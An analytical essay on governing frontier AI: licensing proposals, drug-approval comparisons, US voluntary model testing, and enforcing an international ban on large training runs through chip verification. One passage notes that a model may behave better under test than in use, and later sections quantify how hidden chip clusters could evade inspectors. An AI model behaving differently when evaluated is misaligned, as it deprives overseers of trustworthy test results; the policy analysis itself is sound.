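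Falcon was a good example of how cheap a decent model had become, but a licence like the one Altman wanted would not have covered it. Even at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which is more than those chips can do, its training run would have used 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold in S. 2938. At the same speed, a run at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost $56 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour, excluding staff. A government looking for unlicensed runs of this size would have far fewer developers to investigate than one looking for runs the size of Falcon's. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that a high threshold was "perhaps" more feasible, though they thought it would still require extraordinary powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily.

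Their point about open models has held up better. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. In 2026 the best of these come from China and are some months behind the strongest American models. A Chinese company with no American assets has little to fear from a fine of $1 million a day. S. 2938 also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the threshold, so an American firm that adapted a large enough Chinese model would have to join the programme. But the Energy Department could ask that firm for training data the firm has never seen.

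The third step undervalues delay. If a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and the price halves every year, a group with $1 million can afford one in about seven years. The value of those years depends on what people do with them. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Defenders who can use such a model before criminals have a comparable one can repair the flaws first, so even a few months are valuable. A delay is worth less against a danger that nobody can fix before the delay ends.

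On the fourth step, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that if thousands of apps rely on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them. A job applicant could be rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same software. They added that a few companies would decide what people may say to a chatbot, influence opinion on a huge scale, and gain more power over the rules themselves. These are reasonable worries, but the United States already has only a handful of leading developers, even though it does not require a licence. Licensing should be compared with that market, because comparing it with a market of many equal competitors repeats the mistake Demsetz complained of.

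### A rule that binds only the law-abiding

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noticed that people who call licensing unenforceable also tend to say it would stifle competition. He replied that both can hardly be true, since the rule either stops people from building models or doesn't. He allowed one exception, a rule that harms other developers but not enough to achieve its purpose.

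Licensing can drive out developers who obey the law without stopping those who ignore it. Suppose ten groups could build a certain model. Eight are registered companies that would obey the law, and two would ignore it. If getting a licence is so expensive that six of the eight give up, only two legal developers remain, and the rule has not stopped the two groups most worth stopping. A fireworks ban that only careful people obey has the same problem. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought American restrictions on opioids had cut legal use, and probably total use, but had also driven many people to illegal sellers.

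Mowshowitz is still right that the objections about evasion and competition weaken each other. The two licensed companies can overcharge only if their customers have no alternative. If the unlicensed groups give away a model that is nearly as good, many people will use it instead. Banks and hospitals probably won't, because of the legal risk, so some of the harm to competition remains. A critic can therefore claim widespread evasion and some loss of competition, or little evasion and a large loss, but not widespread evasion and a large loss.

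He also complained that the worries about concentration do not address the reason many people want licences, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction. This is a fair point about priorities, since someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility will accept a lot of monoculture to avoid it. But a licence may do little to prevent extinction if the two groups that ignore the law are the ones that pose the risk.

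Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, describes how people evade licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, but it still has to send out vans with direction-finding equipment to catch pirate radio stations. One station it closed was a laptop and a cheap transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler similarly expects "pirate AI", because open models are free and easy to modify.

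Few people would abolish radio licences because of pirate stations, which are weak and mostly a local nuisance. The comparison with AI therefore leaves open how much harm an unlicensed model could do. Small unlicensed models matter little if only the largest models are dangerous, but if a model that runs on a laptop is dangerous, licensing large training runs would not address the danger.

Wheeler proposes replacing licensing with a new federal agency that sets standards for the effects of all AI, whoever makes it. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio signals although nobody needed a broadcasting licence to sell it. This proposal addresses his complaint that licences enrich the companies that hold them, but not his complaint about pirates, because someone who ignores a licence requirement will presumably ignore a standard too.

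### The comparison with drug approval

Many supporters of licensing want an "FDA for AI", and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would take. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether it may. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator can refuse approval. A firm with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. S. 2938 includes the tests but does not give the regulator the power to refuse approval.

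Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the firm, measure the risk, and observe development and testing. They find that advanced AI meets each condition less well. A drug is a molecule that stays the same after approval, but other companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may make it more dangerous. A model can also do harm before it is released, because a thief who copies it can use it immediately, whereas a drug that fails its trials does no harm if it is never sold.

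Measuring the risk is probably the hardest part. Doctors can recognize liver damage and count how many patients in a trial suffer it, but nobody has statistics on catastrophes caused by AI, because none has happened. Developers mostly rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for dangers somebody has already imagined, and a model may behave better under test than in use.

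Supervision is difficult even in industries that regulators know well. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had agreed to 85 follow-up studies but had completed only 26 five years later. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which about 55% of the clinical trials sampled broke federal rules on reporting results. Officials could fine the sponsors thousands of dollars a day but avoided doing so.

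Guha and colleagues add two problems specific to general-purpose models. First, a crash test can imitate real accidents, but a regulator cannot easily imitate the use of a model that people will apply to law, medicine, programming and tasks nobody has thought of yet. Second, developers update their models often, and each update may change the risks. Requiring a new licence for every update would delay fixes, while requiring none would mean that the regulator's approval applied to a version that had since been replaced.

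The FDA has begun approving plans for future changes to medical devices along with the original product. It had cleared 950 devices that use AI by August 2024, so American officials have some experience with software that changes. Guha and colleagues doubt that the method will transfer easily to advanced AI models, since a device that reads X-rays has a single use. Speed may also be a problem. The FDA's median review of a standard drug took 10.1 months in 2018, much faster than in the 1980s but still very slow for AI.

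Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval regulation for AI is impossible. Drug regulation developed gradually. The first federal drug law, in 1906, gave officials no veto over new medicines. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. Regulators and scientists improved the tests along the way, and European countries eventually tightened their own rules instead of competing to be lax. AI regulators could learn the same way from lighter rules, such as a duty to report test results. However, Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning works badly if nobody can recover from the first serious accident.

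### Constitutional limits

American courts could strike down a badly designed licensing law. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a carefully designed one would probably survive. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so the two are sympathetic to strict rules.

The First Amendment protects some software as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He won in the lower courts, though no decision in his case binds the whole country. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss with one another. They think model weights have a weaker claim to protection, because weights are machine instructions that no human reads. They also expect some protection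 for the text that people produce with a model.

If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to do so is a prior restraint, a limit that applies before anyone has spoken. Courts accept some licensing schemes of this kind if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. Mark and Scher consider an outright moratorium riskier, because it resembles the kind of prior restraint that courts almost always reject. Although some critics dislike licensing as a half-measure, in the United States a ban with a procedure for exceptions may be easier to defend in court than a ban without one.

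Courts would also ask whether the safety tests restrict particular ideas. A rule against models that explain how to make a biological weapon probably does, so it would have to be narrow and serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the threat of biological weapons would persuade a judge more easily than the risk of losing control of an AI, which some courts may find too abstract.

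Mark and Scher conclude that a president cannot create a general AI licence without a new statute, because the Supreme Court now requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. Even with a statute, the agency could spend seven to twelve months on review and public comment, in addition to the time officials need to write the rule. White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days and sometimes 180, and review of the final rule can take another 90. Congress could exempt AI rules from much of this process.

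S. 2938 gives the Energy Department explicit authority, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is hard to change because that requires a joint resolution of Congress. If slow testing did turn the bill into a licensing requirement in practice, it would lack safeguards such as a standard for passing and a deadline.

### Sorting the objections

| Objection | Kind | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
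| Officials cannot find unlicensed training | Scheme-specific while dangerous models need huge data centres; shared once they don't | Oversight of large data centres |
| Foreign developers release similar models | Shared by every purely national licence | An agreement between governments |
| Compute is a poor measure of danger | Definition | A threshold that officials revise, or tests of capability |
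| Every update needs a new licence | Scheme-specific | Advance approval of planned changes |
| A licence restricts speech | Mostly scheme-specific | Clear standards, deadlines and access to courts |
| Agencies write rules too slowly | Scheme-specific | An exemption from Congress |
| Officials may punish companies they dislike | Enforcer | An independent agency |
| Licences protect the largest companies | Disputed | |
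| The regulator knows too little | Disputed | |

The objection about foreign developers is the most serious of those that are easy to classify. It limits how much a national licence can achieve, whatever its design. It doesn't make the licence worthless, since the strongest models are American and a licence could still apply to them first.

#### Concentration of power

This objection arguably applies to particular licensing schemes rather than to licensing itself. Radio licences are scarce, and therefore valuable, because two stations cannot share a frequency and the FCC has to turn applicants away. Nothing limits the number of AI licences. A regulator could license every company that passes its tests and do the testing at public expense, as S. 2938 would. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, only companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run would have to apply.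 A $1 million application would add about 2% to the cost of a $56 million run, which is unlikely to decide who competes.

Licensing may work only when the industry is concentrated. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation depends partly on having few firms, because a regulator can watch only so many. Officials would therefore have little reason to welcome newcomers. Wheeler also notes that radio and television broadcasters persuaded the government over time to weaken or drop most of the public duties attached to their licences, while keeping their protection from competitors. A new agency's intentions would probably worsen over time.

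A high licensing threshold spares small companies but misses dangerous models once they become cheap to train. A low threshold catches those models but burdens small companies. A defender of licensing therefore cannot answer the worry about competition by assuming a high threshold and the worry about evasion by assuming a low one. The objection applies mostly to particular schemes while dangerous models are expensive, and increasingly to all schemes as the models get cheaper.

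#### A regulator that knows too little

The optimists have some evidence here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models by May 2026, including some unreleased ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can see what the models can do. Congress could pay for more staff, or let the government rely on outsiders. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes a proposal by Representative Lori Trahan to accredit private organisations that would work inside AI companies and call in the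 authorities when they find a problem.

Pessimists can point to the same office, whose director, Collin Burns, lost his job after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. The people who understand these models best tend to come from the companies that make them. The government will have less expertise if it rejects them, but hiring them will raise suspicions of bias. Guha and colleagues also doubt that the government can recruit and keep enough technical staff.

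One objection to licensing is that regulators lack the staff and knowledge to tell whether a model is dangerous. The staff shortage is a problem with particular schemes, since more money and steadier politics would help with it. But if nobody yet knows how to tell whether a model is dangerous, even a regulator with excellent engineers can't do it, so the lack of knowledge is a problem for every licensing scheme that exists today.

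Licensing can be worthwhile even if the regulator's tests are poor. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that the tests stop half of the dangerous ones and a fifth of the safe ones. The regulator would block 5 dangerous models and 18 safe ones. Ignoring the cost of testing, this is worthwhile if a dangerous model does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Licensing to prevent minor harms would not meet that threshold, but licensing to prevent catastrophes easily could, provided that the tests find dangerous models more often than chance would.

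If the tests used to decide licences are no better than chance, licences are granted at random. People who fear the worst will then prefer a pause until better tests exist. Others will prefer to leave the decision to developers, though developers rely on the same poor tests and have money at stake. Poor tests therefore count against licensing, but they don't justify having no rule.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

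As of December 2026, the United States has no general licence for advanced AI models, and the government relies on companies to share their models and keep voluntary commitments. The five leading American developers had all agreed by May to let CAISI test models before release. CAISI had no permanent legal standing at the time, and Trahan complained that no federal law governed how companies build, test or release the most powerful systems.

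The administration considered going further, and Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, compared its plans to drug approval. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Trump called off the signing of an executive order in May because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft order was voluntary, however. It asked for access to new models for 90 days before launch and expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. It gave the testing to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, while spy agencies and the Commerce Department argued over who should evaluate models.

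Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Companies may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days, and a classified benchmark determines which ones. The order again states that it creates no licence. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that companies have considerable influence over which models count. It also reports that the investor David Sacks, who lobbied for the changes, said the 30-day limit would let companies take part without delaying releases. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that in July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, ruled out formal licensing.

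The Trump administration finished its detailed framework for testing AI models in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Adam Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he asks which models it covers and whether participating companies may still share models with other governments.

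The order does not legally require a licence, since a company may decline to take part and release its model anyway. But a company might reasonably fear the consequences of declining. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called that step "Orwellian". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the order could let officials use such powers against any company in conflict with the administration.

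If companies join the voluntary framework because they are afraid to refuse, it has the main drawback of a licence without the safeguards that Mark and Scher describe. There is no public standard, and a company that suffers for staying out has no formal licensing decision to challenge in court. A statutory licence could provide both. Critics who oppose licensing because officials might abuse it therefore have at least as much reason to oppose the present arrangement.

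## Enforcing a ban on large AI training runs

An agreement between governments could cover the foreign developers that a national licence misses, and the most detailed draft of one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

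Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their scheme does not exist, so it is not feasible today in the sense used for the fireworks ban. But they expect the politics to change if world leaders come to fear superintelligence, and those leaders would want to know whether the scheme could work.

### The draft agreement

The draft would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers can improve a finished model by training it further, so the draft would cap further training of older models at 10²³ operations. A technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

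These limits are low. The threshold in S. 2938 is a hundred times higher, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025. By then, between 50 and 100 models had passed the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce something dangerous, and because they expect better methods to get more out of the same computing by the time an agreement takes effect.

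The agreement has no end date, but governments are meant to lift it once certain conditions hold, such as a record of solving safety problems over several years. It is therefore a pause that could last decades, combined with a licence requirement for medium-sized runs.

Most of the enforcement scheme concerns chips. It measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these chip clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would have continuous access to the sites, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would also monitor chip factories, which is practical because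 the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious undeclared sites, and a government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 a year, which is enough to follow up good tips but not to search a country. The approval rule is a more obvious weakness, because the coalition's Executive Council must agree unanimously. At first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, much as the permanent members of the Security Council can protect themselves under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because any member can demand a short-notice inspection that the suspect may not refuse, as Scher (2026)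 points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, although no member has ever used this right.

Under the draft, members first respond to violators with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, they may sabotage or seize the chips or, as a last resort, attack the facility. They must state publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop, and other members promise not to retaliate. Countries that never joined face the same treatment. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its registered chips.

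Threats of force probably work only against weaker countries. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include Iraq in the 1990s and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Nobody could credibly threaten to bomb data centres in China or the United States. The scheme can therefore work only if both countries want the ban and each can check that the other is keeping it.

### Why a limit on computing is not enough

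The draft also restricts research, though it concedes that this is normally a bad idea. It does so because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. It cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Some advances also come all at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that no limit on operations would catch it.

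The coalition would therefore control or prohibit research into how to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, how to train them outside monitored sites, and how to build better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Each country would have an agency to advise researchers whose work is close to a restricted topic and punish those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and station auditors in companies.

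These rules are a second ban, separate from the limit on training that they help enforce, just as a ban on selling contraceptives would have been a different law from Connecticut's ban on using them. People who never train a large model would lose the freedom to publish certain ideas, and that loss needs its own justification.

The second ban may also be harder to defend in US courts. Mark and Scher expected judges to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. The closest American precedent is the rule that treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret as soon as someone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, in 1979.

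### Checking the declared chips

A government could break the agreement by misusing chips it has declared, by keeping new chips out of the monitored sites, or by hiding chips it already owns. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight earlier proposals into these three categories. (GPUs are the chips used to train most AI models.) They find that the proposals focus on the misuse of declared chips and cover the other two problems less.

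The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe are at very different stages.

| Layer | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records what the chip runs, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but none is secure enough yet |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with what the owner declared | Needs development |
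| Sensors | Measure power use and similar signals, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Collects information without the other side's help | Already exists |

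Baker and colleagues think that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. For now, a capable government could probably get around the first three, and it is unclear how well the others would work. Whistleblowing and interviews, for example, depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, while they think secure tracking features inside chips are at least two years away. They want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, so that a one-month run would take over eight years.

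Inspectors could pursue this aim by accounting for every hour of chip time. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors can account for 95% of those hours, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the draft allows in a single run. They would have to account for more than 96% of the hours to rule out a forbidden run within the month, and about 99.7% to rule out one spread over a year. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the missing 5% in a month would be little more than 1% of the limit.

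The low limit therefore makes the inspectors' work much harder. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for rules on thousands of chips running for months. Two thousand H100s running for two months do about 10²⁵ operations, ten times what the draft permits, so even all six layers together might not be precise enough to enforce the draft's limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten are still optimistic about declared chips, because inspectors who are unsure can cut the power to the building. This would work, but it could be very disruptive because people use the same chips to run existing AI services. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about new chips for a similar reason. Only a handful of factories make the necessary parts, and governments could halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

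### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term *enforcement breaking point* for the level of computing at which a measure stops working. For the search for hidden chips, they put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. In a test they cite, an automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them.

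This estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. But this is a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records also help. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

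Whether a breaking point of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on the limit. The other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits as high as 10²⁷ operations. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster would need this long to reach each limit:

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ (the draft agreement) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
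| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations per training run looks fairly easy to enforce, since a cluster too small for satellites to find would need more than three years to exceed it. But it would allow training runs up to a thousand times larger than the draft agreement does. The draft's own limit looks harder to enforce, because 100 hidden chips, which would fit in a shipping container, could exceed it in four months.

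The low limit still has a purpose. With the methods of 2025, a state that secretly trained a model at the limit would get something slightly worse than models anyone could already download. A violator would have to exceed the limit many times over to do serious harm. A thousand hidden chips could perform about 30 times the permitted computation in a year. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to produce something dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues want a margin between the limit and the point of danger.

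### How the threshold erodes

The margin shrinks as methods improve. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, would need two years to train that model today and nine days in four years. The coalition could lower the limit, and the head of its technical body could do so immediately for 30 days, but this wouldn't make small clusters any easier to find.

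At the same rate of improvement, the search for hidden chips would eventually stop working. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ operations with present methods, and that a violator is willing to run its chips for a year. Ten thousand H100s do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so a cluster small enough to escape the inspectors cannot yet train the model. After about 1.1 years, better methods would make such a cluster large enough.

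A ban on research could delay this. Scher guesses that making the restricted research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If methods improved at a tenth of their present pace, the search would break down after these periods:

| Smallest hidden cluster that inspectors reliably find | Methods improve at the present pace | Methods improve at a tenth of the pace |
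|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | 5.3 years | 53 years |

Being able to find clusters a tenth the size would extend a ban by only about two years at the present pace of research, but by about 21 years if research slowed to a tenth of that pace. Under these assumptions, restricting research does more to make a ban last than better satellites do.

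The figures in the right-hand column are probably too optimistic. If research effort fell to a tenth, progress would probably fall by less, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. A single advance like the transformer could also deliver 18 years' worth of the slower progress at once. The starting point of 10²⁷ operations is a guess. If the true figure is 10²⁶, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could train a dangerous model in four months with today's methods, so searching for hidden clusters would already be inadequate.

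Every ban that defines large training runs by operations will face erosion, and no inspector can prevent it. How much this matters depends on how long the ban is supposed to last. A pause that works for eleven years may be well worth having even if it fails in the twelfth, provided that people use the time to make AI safer. Erosion will eventually defeat a permanent ban unless research almost stops. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten reported trying extreme restrictions on computing in a forecasting tool whose forecast for transformative AI was then 2040, and being unable to push the date past 2070.

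Legislators could also use a proxy that might stay useful for longer. In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, Ball would regulate companies by their research and development spending instead of regulating models by their size. Companies track this spending accurately because it is tax-deductible. A company that discovers cheaper training methods may well keep spending as much, so it would still be covered. But Ball intended this for supervising known companies, and it would not help find a secret government project, which would have no reason to claim a tax deduction.

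### Policing research

If a lasting ban depends on slowing research, governments need a way to check that research has slowed. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including whistleblower programmes, search warrants, sting operations and automatic review of the code that AI companies write. He recommends whistleblowing and intelligence work for finding secret projects. American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties they collect and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

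The main difficulty is that much of this research uses little compute. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft agreement would not register them, because it does not cover clusters of up to 16 H100s.

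It helps enforcement that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wants to improve the best models eventually needs many more chips. If those chips are in a monitored data centre, inspectors can check whether the training code uses undeclared methods. The small number of relevant people also helps. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, and mention a common belief that a few hundred of them are critical.

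The second advantage may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any staff, leaving few people to interview or to blow the whistle. The two layers that governments could add immediately would lose much of their value, and intelligence agencies would have fewer people to recruit or overhear. As partial compensation, Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. He remains unsure how easy restrictions on research would be to verify.

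### The objection from oppressive power

Some critics think that a ban could work only if governments became tyrannical. According to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay on the possibility of an indefinite pause that a long pause would either collapse or need increasingly draconian pressure between countries, and that it probably could not last indefinitely without a global police state. In the same debate, Nora Belrose said that a successful treaty would require some level of global tyranny. David Manheim replied that no treaty so far had led to global tyranny.

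This worry is reasonable because the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls over time. While training one takes a warehouse of chips, officials can monitor the warehouses. Once it takes only a handful, they have to monitor everyone who has that many, in every country, and a country that refuses to take part stands to gain a great deal. Governments have not managed to get rid of tax havens, where the reward for holding out is much smaller. Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to large-scale computing as one safeguard against abuse, but that safeguard gradually disappears as dangerous models need fewer chips.

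Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it against chemical weapons. They point out that nuclear arms treaties did not bring totalitarianism, and they expect one more ban to make little difference to the power of the state. They think a ban adopted now would not have to be particularly invasive, because the best models still need huge numbers of specialised chips. They acknowledge that a laptop might be enough in ten years if research on algorithms and chips continues, and they want governments to stop that research.

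The critics and the authors therefore agree that enforcement would become more intrusive if methods kept improving. They disagree about whether governments could stop methods from improving without becoming oppressive. American control of encryption, which the government treated as a military technology until 1996, is a more useful comparison than the bans on chemical and nuclear weapons, which mostly control materials and factories. The encryption controls did not turn the country into a police state, but they did not keep strong encryption out of private hands either, and most phones now have it.

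Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their scheme, and they suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and joint control by several governments. But they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology. That is a fair point about that outcome, but they also doubt that anyone can currently make a superintelligence obey, so by their own account it is not the most likely one.

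In his debate with Tegmark, Dean Ball worried about a different kind of power, a monopoly for whichever group was allowed to build superintelligence. The draft agreement forbids both governments and companies from building it, so at first nobody would have this monopoly. But one suggested condition for ending the ban is a globally monitored development project, and whoever ran it would have something close to the monopoly Ball fears.

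Astral Codex Ten disagrees with both sides. It considers worries about world dictatorship silly, because when global treaties fail, it is usually because countries don't sign them or the treaties don't work. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but Astral Codex Ten expects them to stop once the ban interferes with their laptops and gaming machines. If so, the ban would lapse before it became oppressive. Critics can still object that the ban would fail, but then they can't also count the full harm of a lasting tyranny against it.

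The use of force is harder to dismiss, since it could do great damage even if the ban did not last. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a ban may require military action, and point to the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025. They expect most governments to comply willingly, because governments that understood the danger would not want to destroy themselves. But they concede that some government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. A leader who believes that figure may support the ban and still be tempted to cheat, so verification matters most if leaders are worried but not certain.

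Neither side has the evidence it needs. Critics would need to show that progress continues at nearly the same speed when governments forbid the research, or that monitoring a few thousand specialists tends to spread to everyone else. The history of nuclear secrecy and export controls might help with the second question, though no earlier ban dealt with research that people can do on a few computers. Defenders would need to show that a legal ban slows progress enough to keep dangerous models out of reach of small clusters. They could test part of the scheme now by having one team hide a small cluster and another look for it. They could also estimate how much recent progress depended on very large experiments, which the ban would outlaw.

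### What a better design could change

These objections apply to a particular design for enforcing the ban. Negotiators could drop the inspection veto or raise the cap of 20 inspections a year and still keep the ban. They could also change the limit on operations, though a higher limit would permit more dangerous models and a lower one would be harder to enforce. The lack of tested sensors and network taps is a reason to develop them first or rely on inspectors for now.

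Other objections apply to any effective ban on large training runs. People would lose the benefits of more capable models. Participating countries would have to deal with any powerful country that refused to join. As training methods improved, smaller clusters could do the same work, and officials would have to either miss some of them or search in more and more places. A defender of the ban can't promise to control research so that better methods don't erode it, and also promise to watch only large data centres so that enforcement isn't oppressive.

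The scheme a defender needs depends on how long the ban has to last. A pause of a year or two could probably do without restrictions on research, particularly if the limit were high enough for satellites to help enforce it, and it would then affect few people outside the industry. But chips would keep improving during the pause, and as Astral Codex Ten explains, developers could make one large jump when it ended, which may be more dangerous than gradual progress. The draft agreement deals with this by restricting the design of better chips and letting the council limit chip production, but these measures make the pause more expensive. An indefinite ban needs the restrictions on research as well, and so far nobody has shown that they would work.

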